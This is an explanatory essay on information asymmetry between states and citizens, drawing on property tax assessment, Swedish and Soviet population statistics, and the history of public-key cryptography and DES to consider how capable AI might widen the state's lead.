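# Information asymmetry between states and citizens as AI grows more capable

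## What does it mean for a state to know or think more than its citizens?

In economics, information asymmetry means that one party to a relationship knows something relevant to it that the other does not. A government holds tax files, police records and diplomatic cables that few citizens ever see, while citizens know things about their own incomes, homes and opinions that officials can only estimate. Sociologists, economists and political scientists have long studied this imbalance, mostly because it affects whether the public can hold its rulers to account.

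Two parties can hold the same facts and still differ in what they can work out, predict or plan from them. This capability gap is limited between people, because a minister's adviser and a citizen's lawyer have roughly the same kind of mind. It might grow much larger if a government had AI systems that reason far better than any the public can use, though whether that would be new in history is an open question.

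A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone with the hardware can run it. Compute is the hardware and running time used to train or run AI models.

### Four advantages in one tax bill

A state can have an advantage over a citizen in secrets, data about people, trained experts and thinking ability. A disputed property tax bill involves all four. Suppose a homeowner in Chicago believes the county has overvalued her house and is therefore overtaxing her.

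Secrecy used to be her first obstacle. Until 2019, according to i360Gov's *Cook County, Ill., Opens Access to Residential Assessment Code*, outsiders needed a Freedom of Information request or a court order to get the assessor's valuation code. Then the assessor, Fritz Kaegi, put the code and data online. Such disclosure ends a secret at once, and it seems to have changed behaviour inside the office. Ross, an official there, told Government Technology that the public goes over the material "with a fine-tooth comb" and that a single mistake can overtax a home by hundreds of dollars.

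The homeowner knows her own house better than any official does, but the state also has data about everyone else's. The assessor's staff run a mass appraisal model on tens of thousands of data points rather than valuing homes one at a time, as the office explains in *Cook County Assessor's Office Wins National Awards for Transparency and Fairness*. The county released this data along with the code, which helps her too. But this remedy does not extend far beyond property, because no government could publish everyone's tax returns or medical records without harming the people it meant to inform.

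The homeowner now has the files but cannot interpret them. The assessor's office concedes in *Does Location Really Matter* that its public repository "still requires a sophisticated understanding of data science, machine learning, and programming". It has since built a simpler tool that shows owners how recent sales affected their assessments, but the explanation still comes from the office whose figure she disputes. She could instead hire an expert. Many Dutch homeowners used agencies that filed automated objections and appeals and charged nothing unless they won. According to the Supreme Court of the Netherlands in *The Tax Division*, an act in force since 2024 hurt these agencies' business by reducing the legal costs payable in such cases. The legislature's stated aim was to end overcompensation. Whether or not the act was justified, it shows that a state can change how much expertise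 its citizens can afford.

Even if the homeowner had the code, the data and a degree in statistics, the county tax office would still have an advantage in thinking ability, meaning how much reasoning each side can do and how hard a problem each can solve. She has a few free evenings, while the office has a staff and computers and can try thousands of versions of the model in the time she tries three. Publishing more files wouldn't reduce this advantage, because she would still have to reason from them, and another ten thousand pages may leave her further behind. The difference is modest in this case, since a good statistician with a free month could probably rebuild the model. It would be more serious if the office's reasoning were beyond anyone she could hire.

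A state can also have a powerful tool without understanding it. AlgorithmWatch's *Dutch city uses algorithm to assess home value* describes a case in which an owner asked the Amsterdam court of appeal how the municipality had reached a value of €320,000. The municipality could not answer because its own officials did not know.

### Why the gap matters

In *Bureaucracy*, the German sociologist Max Weber compared the political master of a trained civil service to a "dilettante" facing an expert. He thought this was true whether the master was a king, an elected president, a parliament or a whole people voting in referendums. When Frederick the Great issued irate decrees abolishing serfdom, for example, Prussian officials ignored them as the passing notions of an amateur. Weber argued that officials increase their advantage through secrecy. He accepted that diplomacy and military planning require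 some secrecy, but thought civil servants used the "office secret" far more widely because they prefer a parliament that is poorly informed and therefore weak.

He did not conclude that whoever knows most must rule. He pointed out that slaves were indispensable to slave economies yet had no power. Rulers could also defend themselves, for example by seating several experts on a council and having them check one another. A constitutional king often controlled his officials better than an absolute monarch could, because he learned from public criticism what his officials would not tell him. By that argument, a ruler who keeps the public uninformed loses a source of information about his own government.

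Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, turned a related complaint into algebra. In his model a bureau exchanges its whole output for a whole budget, all or nothing, and its head wants the largest budget available. If Q is the quantity of the service, the sponsor, usually a legislature, will pay at most

B = aQ − (b/2)Q²

and the lowest possible cost is

TC = cQ + dQ².

The bureau's budget has to cover its costs. With Niskanen's own numbers (a = 200, b = 1, c = 75, d = 0.25), a competitive industry would supply 100 units for 10,000. The bureau supplies about 167 units for 19,444, and the extra spending cancels all the benefit that consumers would otherwise have enjoyed. Its budget only just covers the minimum cost, so the waste comes from supplying too much of the service. When demand is higher, with a at 400, the same formulas give an output of 400 units, a budget of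 80,000 and a minimum cost of 70,000. The legislature cannot see the spare 10,000, which Niskanen explains by saying that the bureau has no incentive "to either know or reveal" its minimum cost. If nobody in the bureau has worked out that cost, no document contains it and a disclosure law cannot reveal it.

Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, objected that Niskanen's legislature behaves very strangely, because it shows the bureau the most it would ever pay and then lets the bureau choose. In their version, a legislative committee makes the final decision, and the size of the budget depends mainly on how the legislature organises its oversight. This fair correction moves some of the blame from officials to politicians, but the committee still has to decide using the bureau's cost figures, which may be wrong.

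Citizens have less reason than legislators to make the effort. Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, reasoned that a rational person gathers information only while the expected gain is worth more than the time and money it takes. Suppose the right party's victory is worth $10,000 to a voter, and the chance that one vote decides the election is one in a million. The expected gain from voting correctly is then one cent. Even when the documents are free, the time needed to absorb them is almost always worth more than that. A well-informed electorate would benefit nearly everyone, including those who did none of the reading, so most people leave it to others. Downs allowed for exceptions, such as people who enjoy politics or who want to lobby. As a result, the informed tend to be those with money and a stake in a policy, and governments give them extra weight.

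The homeowner may save hundreds of dollars by studying her own assessment, and her appeal determines her own bill. Checking whether the model treats poorer neighbourhoods fairly would help the whole county but gain her almost nothing. By Downs's logic, few people will check. Ross's remark about the fine-tooth comb suggests that some do anyway, and a few may be enough to catch errors in public code.

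### Legibility and the narrow corridor

Officials can act only on what they have managed to record. The political scientist and anthropologist James C. Scott used the word "legibility" for how far officials have recorded a society in forms that a state can read and act on. His essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) opens with a Connecticut road that people in Durham call the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call the Durham Road. Those names work well for both towns, but an ambulance dispatcher needs the name Route 77 because there are several Durham Roads in the area.

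Scott also describes a forerunner of the Chicago tax model. From the 1790s until 1917, France taxed houses by their doors and windows, so an assessor could estimate the size of a home by walking around it. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, which damaged rural health for more than a century. When a state measures one feature of life, it gives people a reason to change that feature and learns little about the rest.

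Scott sympathized with the people officials were counting. The economist Brad DeLong, replying in *Perhaps Sometimes* (Cato Unbound, 2010), argued that a state that cannot see a locality cannot protect its people from bandits or local strongmen, while a state that can see everything may prey on them itself. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call the safe ground between these dangers the "narrow corridor". It lies between a despotic Leviathan, a state strong enough to suppress society, and an absent Leviathan, one too weak to keep order or protect rights. A country stays in the corridor only while state and society grow stronger together, each pushing back against the other.

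Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply the idea to artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that matches or exceeds people at all decision-making tasks. They think it could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Cheap automated monitoring would make society far more legible to the state and could bring nearly perfect enforcement. Their example is the 2022 recall of Tesla driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty crossings, as human drivers regularly do. Diffusion, the spread of a capability from those who first had it to everyone else, works in the opposite direction, because citizens and companies could use AI to create financial structures or false identities too intricate for officials to follow. They expect a "legibility arms race" between the state and society.

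Their discussion of American income tax complicates the picture. The tax authority audits people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, at a high rate, partly because a crude rule-based program can check their simple returns but not the complicated returns of the rich. In this case, the state's lack of ability hurts the poor most, and a more capable tax authority might be fairer.

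### Who is "the state"?

So far "the state" has stood for several bodies that know different things. The Dutch municipality had a model it could not explain to a court. Weber's parliament, and very often his king, depend on what civil servants choose to tell them. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) observes that diplomacy treats a government as a single actor even though its decisions come out of internal coalitions and bureaucratic processes. This simplification can mislead on questions of accountability, because an intelligence agency may be far ahead of the public and equally far ahead of the legislators and judges who are supposed to supervise it. Giving "the state" a better AI system could therefore strengthen the executive against the courts without changing what citizens can do.

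*The Digital Gorilla* also counts enterprises as an actor separate from the state and the people (and argues for treating some AI systems as a fourth). Weber thought private firms were the only group better informed in their own field than officials, because a firm loses money when it makes mistakes. He also thought secrets were safer in company books than in government files. AI companies fit this description closely, since they, rather than ministries, train today's frontier models. A company that keeps its best model to itself has exclusive access, meaning that only a small group may use a capability that others lack. Both the government and the public can then be excluded.

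### How to measure the gap

The corridor image provides no scale for measurement. Comparing a tax office with a codebreaking agency, or either with an AI company, requires something closer to a unit of measurement, and no single number is enough.

- Access lag is the time, in years or months, between one party getting a technique or model and another party getting its equal.
- The labour ratio compares the skilled work that each side can put into a question, whether people or machines do it.
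- The ceiling is the hardest problem that each side can solve at all.
- Coverage is the share of people or events that each side can observe.

These measures can change independently. For the Chicago homeowner, the access lag on the assessor's code has been close to zero since 2019, and the published data give her nearly the same coverage of local house sales as the county has. The labour ratio still heavily favours the county. Her ceiling is probably about equal to the county's if she can pay a statistician.

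More labour does not necessarily raise a state's ceiling, meaning the hardest problem it can solve. A thousand clerks can check about a thousand times as many tax returns as one clerk, because the work is easy to divide, but they may be no closer to breaking a cipher that defeated the first. With AI, labour and ceiling are harder to separate. Bullock and his co-authors describe research in which a model gives better answers when it can use more compute on a question, so a larger budget buys more work and, up to a point, better work. A ministry and a citizens' group could download the same open-weight model on the same day, and the ministry could still solve problems that the group could not, because it could run the model with more compute.

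## How large was the gap when states kept the records and the numbers?

For most of recorded history, subjects could not use the state's files because they could not read. The Egyptologist John Baines estimated that 1 to 5 per cent of ancient Egyptians were literate. Zinn's *Literacy, Pharaonic Egypt* also cites higher estimates, of up to 15 per cent for a town like Lahun, where the state housed the people who built and ran its pyramids. The national rate seems to have risen from about 1 per cent in the third millennium BC to 7 per cent in the fourth century BC.

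All of these figures are shaky, since nobody counted readers at the time. Historians estimate the size of the population, list the surviving monuments and known writers, and concentrate on the elite, so a mistake at any step affects the result. Literacy also varied greatly by place. At Deir el-Medina, the village of the craftsmen who cut the royal tombs, most men could probably read and write in some periods, according to Scientific American, while the rate for the whole country was 1 or 2 per cent. It is also unclear who should count as a reader. When the pharaoh Akhenaten sent men to remove the god Amun's name from monuments, some of them recognised the name but could not read the text around it, so they hacked the same signs out of unrelated words.

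The usual starting point for estimating literacy in Greece and Rome is William Harris's *Ancient Literacy* (1989), which argued that little more than 10 per cent of people could read and write, because there were no public schools and no technology for copying texts in bulk. The *Manual of Roman Everyday Writing Volume 2* points out that Harris relied largely on stone inscriptions and literary works, which leaves out much everyday writing on other materials. Sabine Hübner tried to measure literacy more directly by studying signatures on leases in Roman Egypt, as Kolb reports in *Literacy in Ancient Everyday Life*. She found that at least a third of male landowners could sign their names, but hardly more than 1 per cent of female landowners could. Landowners were better off than most people, so the rate for the whole population must have been lower.

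### What the scribe knew

History Today's *Scribe Like an Ancient Egyptian* describes how scribes recorded a cattle census every two years, measured fields for tax and checked grain deliveries. A farmer could not see what the scribe had written, or whether his neighbour had paid at the same rate. In Roman Egypt, people who could not write partly remedied this by asking a literate relative or paying a professional to read and draw up documents for them, but they then depended on that person's honesty.

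The pharaoh depended on the scribes too. Smithsonian Magazine's *Stressed About Taxes?* describes how scribes and provincial governors reported too little to the state and kept the difference, or charged peasants more than they owed. Taxpayers also cheated, by hiding stones in the grain. The officials between the state and the taxpayers often had the best information, which was also Weber's complaint about the Prussian civil service.

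Innis (1949), in *The Bias of Communication*, called this kind of control a monopoly of knowledge. In Egypt and Babylonia, mainly priests held it, and the difficulty of hieroglyphs and cuneiform protected it. Innis thought the monopoly broke at the edges of these empires, where trading peoples borrowed only the simplest Egyptian signs. The Phoenicians used twenty-two consonants, and the Greeks then turned five of the Phoenician letters into vowels. He also believed the monopoly hurt the rulers, because a state tied to a difficult script resisted change.

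The literacy estimates support him only in part. Harris's figure for the Greeks and Romans, who had an alphabet, is not far above the 7 per cent for Egypt in the fourth century BC. If difficult scripts had been the main barrier, many more Greeks and Romans should have been able to read. Schools, cheap copies and a reason to read probably mattered at least as much as the number of signs in a script.

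### Facts that nobody has until someone adds them up

A villager who can read still knows only her own village. Every householder knows how many people live in his home, and a good priest may know the number in his parish, but nobody knows the total for a kingdom until someone collects the local counts. Whoever has those counts can also work out a death rate or the number of men of fighting age, which nobody could learn from local knowledge alone.

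William the Conqueror ordered a survey of this kind for England at Christmas 1085. His commissioners took sworn evidence from local juries about who held each manor, its value before the Conquest, its current value and whether it could yield more. Clerks condensed the answers into Domesday Book. The jurors knew their own manors, but only the king could now compare the holdings of every baron in almost every county.

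Domesday Book was not printed until 1783, but people could get certified extracts from it long before then. In 1377 villagers across southern England paid for these extracts, hoping to prove that their manors had once belonged to the Crown and that they therefore owed their lords fewer services. The lords complained to Parliament, which took their side.

British officials who ran the 1872 census of Bengal expected to find Muslims clustered around the old capitals of Muslim rulers, but found enormous numbers of them farming the eastern delta. *The Rise of Islam and the Bengal Frontier* (Richard Eaton, 1993) recounts their surprise. Neither the government nor the farmers had known how many there were. The British published their census results, so Indian politicians could use them too. When a deputation of Muslim leaders asked the viceroy for separate political representation in 1906, it cited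 the census count of more than 62 million Muslims in India. But British officials had chosen the census categories, including religion and caste, which shaped what people could argue about.

### Sweden's secret population

Sweden built a permanent system for counting its people and then kept the total secret. A church law of 1686 required every priest to list his parishioners house by house and to record births, marriages, deaths and moves, but for decades nobody added the lists together. An official named Jakob von Hökerstedt proposed a similar counting system in about 1728. The royal council rejected it, comparing it to King David's census of Israel, which brings a plague in the Bible.

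By the 1740s Sweden's leaders had come to worry that the country had too few people. It had lost much of its empire and a great many men in the Great Northern War of 1700–1721. In 1746 the Academy of Sciences sent the Diet, the Swedish parliament, a population estimate by its secretary, Pehr Elvius. He used a figure of about 70,000 births a year to estimate that Sweden and Finland, then one kingdom, had 2,097,000 people. The Academy was willing to publish his methods but thought only the government should see the results.

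The Diet's Secret Committee, which dealt with defence, foreign affairs and finance, approved a plan for regular tables in December 1747. Nobles, clergy and burghers sat on the committee, but peasants, who had their own chamber in the Diet, did not. Most of the people who would appear in the tables therefore had no say over who could read them.

The government accepted the plan on 3 February 1748, and the Tabellverket, or Table System, began work in 1749. Each priest filled in forms for births, marriages and deaths, with 33 causes of death, and another that counted the living by sex, age, marital status and occupation. Deans, cathedral chapters and county governors added up the figures in turn, so that the chancery in Stockholm could produce a general table for the kingdom.

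Hjelt (1900), in *Det svenska tabellverkets uppkomst, organisation och tidigare verksamhet*, used unpublished archives to reconstruct the rules on secrecy. The figures for births, marriages and deaths would go to the Academy and the medical board for practical use, but the size of the population was "a great secret" for the king and his government. Only the State Office, which managed public money, would receive a copy of the general table. Other departments had to petition for extracts, and governors and bishops had to keep their copies under seal. The planners feared that Sweden's enemies would learn how few people it had, and therefore how weak it was. The committee planned the secrecy two years before the first count, which contradicts a popular version, repeated by the news site The Local, that officials hid the total because it was lower than expected.

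The secret population figures were not very accurate. The tables for 1749, the first year, were not ready until 1755. Clerks counted 2,082,005 people when they added up the tables by age, 2,124,662 by marital status and 2,070,469 by social class. The accompanying report gave the total as 2,132,619. Elvius had estimated the population to within 2 per cent of that figure without a census. Västerås county seemed to lose more than a fifth of its people between 1751 and 1754, probably because someone had left out the part that lay in another diocese.

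Some of the errors may have been deliberate. Sjöström writes in *Svensk statistik 250 år* that peasants and clergy distrusted the project because they expected the state would use it to tax and conscript people. The astronomer Pehr Wargentin, who succeeded Elvius at the Academy and did much of the analysis, wondered whether people had misreported ages around 15 and 60 to avoid taxes and conscription.

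Politicians still acted on the figures. In 1756 a committee of the Diet read the first tables and called for more doctors, midwives and hospitals, which seems a sensible response to high mortality. Errors in the tables also led the committee to believe that 6,000 to 7,000 people were emigrating every year, and it proposed measures to keep them at home. Wargentin, who had once supported this estimate, disproved it in print in 1780.

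Wargentin wanted the findings in public view much earlier. In essays of 1754 and 1755 he used the figures on births and deaths to argue for better medical care, and he asked permission for the Academy to publish a short extract every year. He thought the priests would take more care over their forms if they could see what the forms were for. Making a secret of the country's economic condition, he added, could not occur to a government as wise as Sweden's. (The government had of course done much the same with its population.)

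In 1761 the Tables Commission, the permanent body that had taken over the work, made the same request to the Diet. Its report was so long that the Diet set up a special committee to speed things up, and several deputies had to swear an oath of silence before joining. A royal letter of 13 July 1762 finally instructed the Commission to publish suitable findings in the Academy's journal each year. Officials still considered the population total too dangerous to include. It came out in 1764, in an essay that the Commission had ordered its secretary, Edvard Fredrik Runeberg, to write.

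In October 1765 Bishop Petter Filenius told a committee of the Swedish Diet that he had found a printed table in a bookshop giving the population of every province. He thought publishing it was neither useful to the kingdom nor prudent, because foreign powers could learn Sweden's real strength from it. The committee referred the matter to the chancery, and a few months later refused to show the Tables Commission's report to the Diet's own committee on trade and manufactures. It gave way only after the Secret Committee noted that the members had sworn an oath.

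The annual publications never became regular, and the Commission issued its first printed report, on the years 1811–15, only in 1818, according to Guinchard's *Sweden* (1914). The access lag was therefore about 15 years for the population total and nearly 70 for regular reports. Secrecy did keep the figures from some foreigners. Johann Peter Süssmilch, a leading Prussian writer on population, was still using outdated guesses for Sweden in 1765. But secrecy probably gave little military protection, because an enemy who could find out the number of births could estimate the population without the sealed table. Wargentin had told his readers that multiplying births by 29 gave a fair estimate of the population outside the big towns. With Elvius's 70,000 births, this comes to 2,030,000, less than 5 per cent below the official total.

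### How the numbers reached the public

The Diet that heard Filenius's complaint later passed the world's first freedom-of-information law, the Freedom of the Press Act of December 1766. It ended most censorship and gave people the right to obtain and print many official documents. One of its main champions was Anders Chydenius, a priest from Finland who knew the population tables well and, Sjöström suggests, may have drawn on Wargentin's essays. But Gustav III seized power in 1772 and later restricted the press, while the Tabellverket carried on with very little money. Sjöström speculates that the king may have found statistics too critical of society.

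A century earlier, the London merchant John Graunt had shown how much an outsider could do with public figures. The city had posted weekly lists of deaths since the 1590s to warn of plague. Graunt spent years studying these lists and checking how the searchers, a group of older women, decided on each cause of death. In 1662 he published estimates of London's population and its division by sex, and tables of what people died from. Nobody in government had done better work on the subject, although the lists had been available for decades. The Royal Society elected him a member although he lacked the usual qualifications.

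Jacques Necker, who ran France's royal finances, published an account of them, the *Compte rendu au roi*, in February 1781. The king's budget had been a state secret until then, and the account sold tens of thousands of copies. Necker wanted lenders to trust the Crown, and he pointed to Britain, where open accounts helped the government borrow. His figures showed a surplus of about 10 million livres, but they left out the extraordinary costs of the American war, and later ministers disputed the figures. Readers could now argue about the numbers, but they could not inspect the accounts behind them.

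Governments then began to publish enormous quantities of tables on crime, disease, suicide and trade. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this an "avalanche of printed numbers", and it was heaviest between about 1820 and 1840. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials under suspicion defend themselves with figures and fixed rules that outsiders can examine, while those whose authority is secure can rely on private judgement. Necker fits this pattern, since he needed loans from people who had reason to doubt him. If Porter is right, openness depends on the state needing something from the people who ask for the numbers.

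Published statistics also left officials with a good deal of influence. Alain Desrosières argued in *The Politics of Large Numbers* that people must agree on a category, such as unemployment, before anyone can count it. A government and its critics can then argue over the same figure, but the available figures may not cover what the critics most want to know. This could happen to any Bengali whose concerns were not on the census form.

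Printed tables were useful only to people who could read them. In Sweden, the household examinations recorded in the parish registers also tested whether people could read their catechism, so reading became common there before the state built schools. Elsewhere, mass literacy owed more to compulsory schooling, which England introduced in 1880 and France in 1882. Freedom-of-information laws later let people request records that officials had not chosen to publish. The United States passed its law in 1966 and Britain in 2000.

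Many countries also gave their statistical offices legal independence, so that ministers could not easily adjust an embarrassing figure. This protection can be weak. Andreas Georgiou, who took over the Greek statistical office in 2010, raised the official figure for the government's 2009 deficit to 15.4 per cent of GDP. The European Union's statistical office accepted his figures, but in 2017 a Greek court convicted him of breach of duty because he had not put them to a vote of his board.

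### Soviet figures

The Soviet Union had no such protection. Its census of January 1937 counted about 162 million people, millions fewer than Stalin's earlier claims implied, partly because of the famine of 1932–33. The government annulled the census, had several of its organisers shot, and kept the results unpublished for half a century. A new census in 1939 produced a more acceptable figure of about 170 million. In *The Population of the Soviet Union* (1946), the American demographer Frank Lorimer nevertheless estimated the losses between 1926 and 1939 from the published results of those years' censuses.

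Economists did the same kind of work on Soviet output. Abram Bergson and his colleagues in the United States took the physical quantities that Soviet sources still published, such as tonnes of steel, and valued them at more realistic prices. In 1987 the Soviet economist Grigorii Khanin and the journalist Vasily Selyunin published their own recalculation in a Moscow magazine. They estimated that national income had grown six- or sevenfold since 1928, compared with about ninetyfold in the official figures. Outsiders with partial data had clearly produced a better account of Soviet growth than the government had given its people, although Western estimates also had faults, and critics later accused the CIA of overestimating the size of the Soviet economy.

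Soviet leaders did not necessarily know the truth either. Factory managers exaggerated their output because their bonuses depended on meeting the plan. In the 1970s and early 1980s, officials in Uzbekistan reported huge quantities of cotton that did not exist, and Moscow paid for it. Egyptian scribes had also cheated the pharaoh with false figures, though they reported too little. A government that punishes people for bad news is likely to hear less of it. Soviet citizens could not correct the record because they were not allowed to see it.

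### Scoring the cases

The four measures give rough scores for these cases.

| Case | Access lag | Labour ratio | Ceiling | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Egypt | Indefinite for most farmers | Strongly favours the state | Similar for trained people | Fields, herds and harvests, with much cheating |
| Domesday Book | About 700 years to print, but much less for those who bought extracts | Strongly favours the Crown | Similar | Land in most of England |
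| Sweden from 1749 | 15 years for the total, nearly 70 for regular reports | Thousands of priests and officials against a few scholars | Similar | Nearly everyone, with errors |
| Published statistics in the nineteenth century | Often a few years or less | Favours the state in collection, less so in analysis | Similar | Wide, but in official categories |
| Soviet Union | About 50 years for the 1937 census | Favours the state, though foreign governments also paid for analysis | Similar, and outsiders sometimes did better | Very wide, but often false |

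States had their largest and most lasting advantage in coverage, because only they could make thousands of priests, jurors or factory managers report. But the information was only as good as what those people were willing to write down. The delay before citizens could see the figures was mostly a political choice. Sweden could have published its population total in 1755, when the first tables were ready, and France could have published its accounts long before Necker.

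The ceiling hardly differed between states and outsiders in any of these cases, because once outsiders had enough of the figures, they could do the same calculations as the state's experts. The experts and the outsiders were often the same sort of people. Wargentin, for example, was an astronomer who worked on the population tables without pay.

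## How far ahead of the public were states in cryptography, and are they still?

States' lead in cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, has a different source from their lead in census data. Only a king could make every parish report, so he could keep the population total to himself. The strength of a cipher depends on mathematics, which anyone with training and time can work on, so a state that is ahead in cryptography has worked out something that outsiders have not. Historians can also date this lead, because scholars publish their discoveries and agencies have declassified some of theirs.

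### Public-key encryption, invented twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and whoever carried the key could lose it or sell it. An army with thousands of radios had to deliver thousands of keys. Public-key encryption removes the need to deliver secret keys. Each person has two related keys, publishing one and keeping the other private. Anyone can scramble a message with the published key, much as anyone can snap an open padlock shut, but only the private key will unscramble it.

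RSA, the best-known system, works because two large prime numbers are easy to multiply but hard to recover from their product. In a toy version, the owner picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with the number 3. A stranger who wants to send her the message 4 multiplies three 4s together to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Because the owner knows the two primes, she can work out a matching private number, 7. She raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. Anyone can factor 33, but a typical real key uses a product of more than 600 digits.

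James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed in an internal report of January 1970 that public-key encryption was possible in principle, but he had no practical method. He took a hint from a wartime American telephone study in which the person receiving a call added noise to the line and then subtracted it. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had recently joined GCHQ, heard about the problem in late 1973 and solved it in an evening with what was essentially RSA. In 1974 his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a shared key while an eavesdropper listens to everything they send.

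Researchers outside government made the same discoveries independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public keys in 1976, along with the key-agreement method that Williamson had found. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT announced RSA in 1977. The access lag was therefore about six years for Ellis's idea, four for Cocks's method and two for Williamson's. The public did not learn of the earlier work until GCHQ disclosed it in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

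GCHQ gained little from being first. The calculations were slow on the equipment of the time, and the agency seems to have made no great use of the methods before the academics published. Outsiders turned the same ideas into products, and public-key methods came to protect online banking and shopping. GCHQ was ahead mainly because Ellis had thought to ask the question, and the fact that Cocks answered it in an evening suggests that the agency was no more capable than a good university.

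### What IBM and the NSA knew about DES

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer, since a thief who tapped the line could copy the message that authorises a withdrawal and send it repeatedly. IBM designed a cipher, which the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, advised IBM on the design. The government published the whole cipher, but neither IBM nor the NSA would explain why it was designed that way.

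Seventeen years later, *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994), written by a member of the design team, explained that IBM had designed DES to resist what is now called differential cryptanalysis, a technique the public had not yet discovered.

DES scrambles a message in 64-bit blocks with a 56-bit key, repeating the same operation for sixteen rounds. Each round mixes part of the key into half of the block and feeds the result through eight lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. A codebreaker who tries to follow one message through the rounds soon loses track of it, because unknown key bits enter at every table.

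Differential cryptanalysis avoids this by following two messages at once. Suppose somebody adds the same secret number to 12 and to 17. A spy cannot know either result, but he knows that the results differ by 5. DES combines bits rather than adding ordinary numbers, but the key still cancels out of the difference between the two messages as they enter the tables.

The tables then change that difference in a way the codebreaker cannot predict with certainty, but some changes are more likely than others. Coppersmith notes that for one input difference, only eight of the sixteen possible output differences can occur, and one of them occurs for eight of the 32 possible pairs of inputs. A codebreaker can choose a likely change in each round and combine these choices into a predicted pattern for the whole cipher. Almost every pair of messages will depart from the pattern somewhere. When a pair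 finally comes out with the predicted difference, he assumes that it followed the pattern throughout, and from that he can deduce part of the key.

IBM's designers chose the tables so that no single bet had better than a one-in-four chance. They also arranged the connections between rounds so that any useful pattern had to pass through an average of at least 1.6 tables per round. A pattern covering twelve rounds would need about 19 successful bets. If the bets are independent, the chance of winning them all is less than one in 270 billion. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who developed the attack in public, estimated that breaking DES this way would take about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing. The attacker would also have to get the victim's machine to encrypt them, which made the attack impractical.

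IBM's team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and called it the "T attack". It did not appear in the open literature until 16 years later, when Sean Murphy used it against a Japanese cipher in a 1990 paper, soon followed by Biham and Shamir's papers. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the technique secret, even from its customers, because it worked against many ciphers and publishing it would have weakened America's advantage over other countries. Steven Levy reports in his history *Crypto* (2001) that IBM's researchers found the technique themselves and that the NSA apparently knew it already.

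Many people took the silence as a sign that the NSA had planted a "trap door" in the tables. Coppersmith wrote partly to answer them, and he had an interest in defending his own design. But Biham and Shamir had already found that replacing the tables with random ones made DES much easier to break, which supports him. The public had suspected a weakness in what was actually a strength because it couldn't examine the secret reasoning behind the tables. A Senate committee cleared the NSA of tampering in 1978, but it published only a short summary, so doubters had to take the committee's word as well.

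DES did have a serious weakness that outsiders could see, which was its 56-bit key. In 1977 Diffie and Hellman complained that the key was too short and estimated that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day. The Senate committee's summary confirmed that the NSA had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was enough. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days. The critics had been right about the key length, which they could check with arithmetic. Checking the tables required knowing a secret technique, and the critics had been wrong about those.

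### How long did the lead last?

A smaller episode suggests a shorter lag. In 1995 the NSA had a slight change made to the government's standard hash function, which condenses a file into a short fingerprint. It cited a flaw but did not explain it. Three years later Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published an attack that worked on the old version but not the new one.

| Discovery | Known in secret | Published | Access lag |
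|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | GCHQ, 1970 | 1976 | About 6 years |
| A practical method, RSA | GCHQ, 1973 | 1977 | About 4 years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | GCHQ, 1974 | 1976 | About 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974, and apparently the NSA | 1990 | At least 16 years |
| The flaw in the first standard hash function | NSA, by 1995 | 1998 | At least 3 years |

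An average of these leads would be misleading, because three of the rows belong to one story and the list can include only discoveries that outsiders have since made or agencies have since disclosed. If the NSA found something in 1985 that it has kept secret and nobody else has found, its lead is now more than forty years long but missing from the table. There are occasional signs of such work. In 2012 researchers analyzed Flame, spyware that press reports attributed to the United States and Israel, and found that its makers had forged a Microsoft certificate using an unpublished version of a known attack. The general idea had been public for several years, so the lead looks real but small.

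### Attempts to hold on to it

Once academics began working on codes, the American government had to decide whether to stop them. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the first few years. In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers received a letter warning that talks at its upcoming symposium, which included several important papers on cryptography, might break the law on arms exports. The letter came from Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who gave only his home address. A Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own initiative. The symposium went ahead, with professors presenting some of their students' papers so that their universities would back them in court.

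The Patent Office had stronger powers. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device and received an order to keep it secret. Violating the order carried a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order did not give a reason, an end date or a way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle got a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they had planned to sell. Both orders caused an outcry in the press, and the government withdrew them within months.

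The NSA also tried to influence research more quietly, through grants. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, had agreed to show the NSA the cryptography proposals it received. In 1980 the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, objected to proposals from Adleman and Rivest, two of the three inventors of RSA. He thought publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and he suggested they talk to the NSA about funding instead. The foundation funded both projects anyway, but it required Adleman to withhold anything that might need classifying for up to sixty days while it reviewed the work. MIT negotiated different wording for Rivest.

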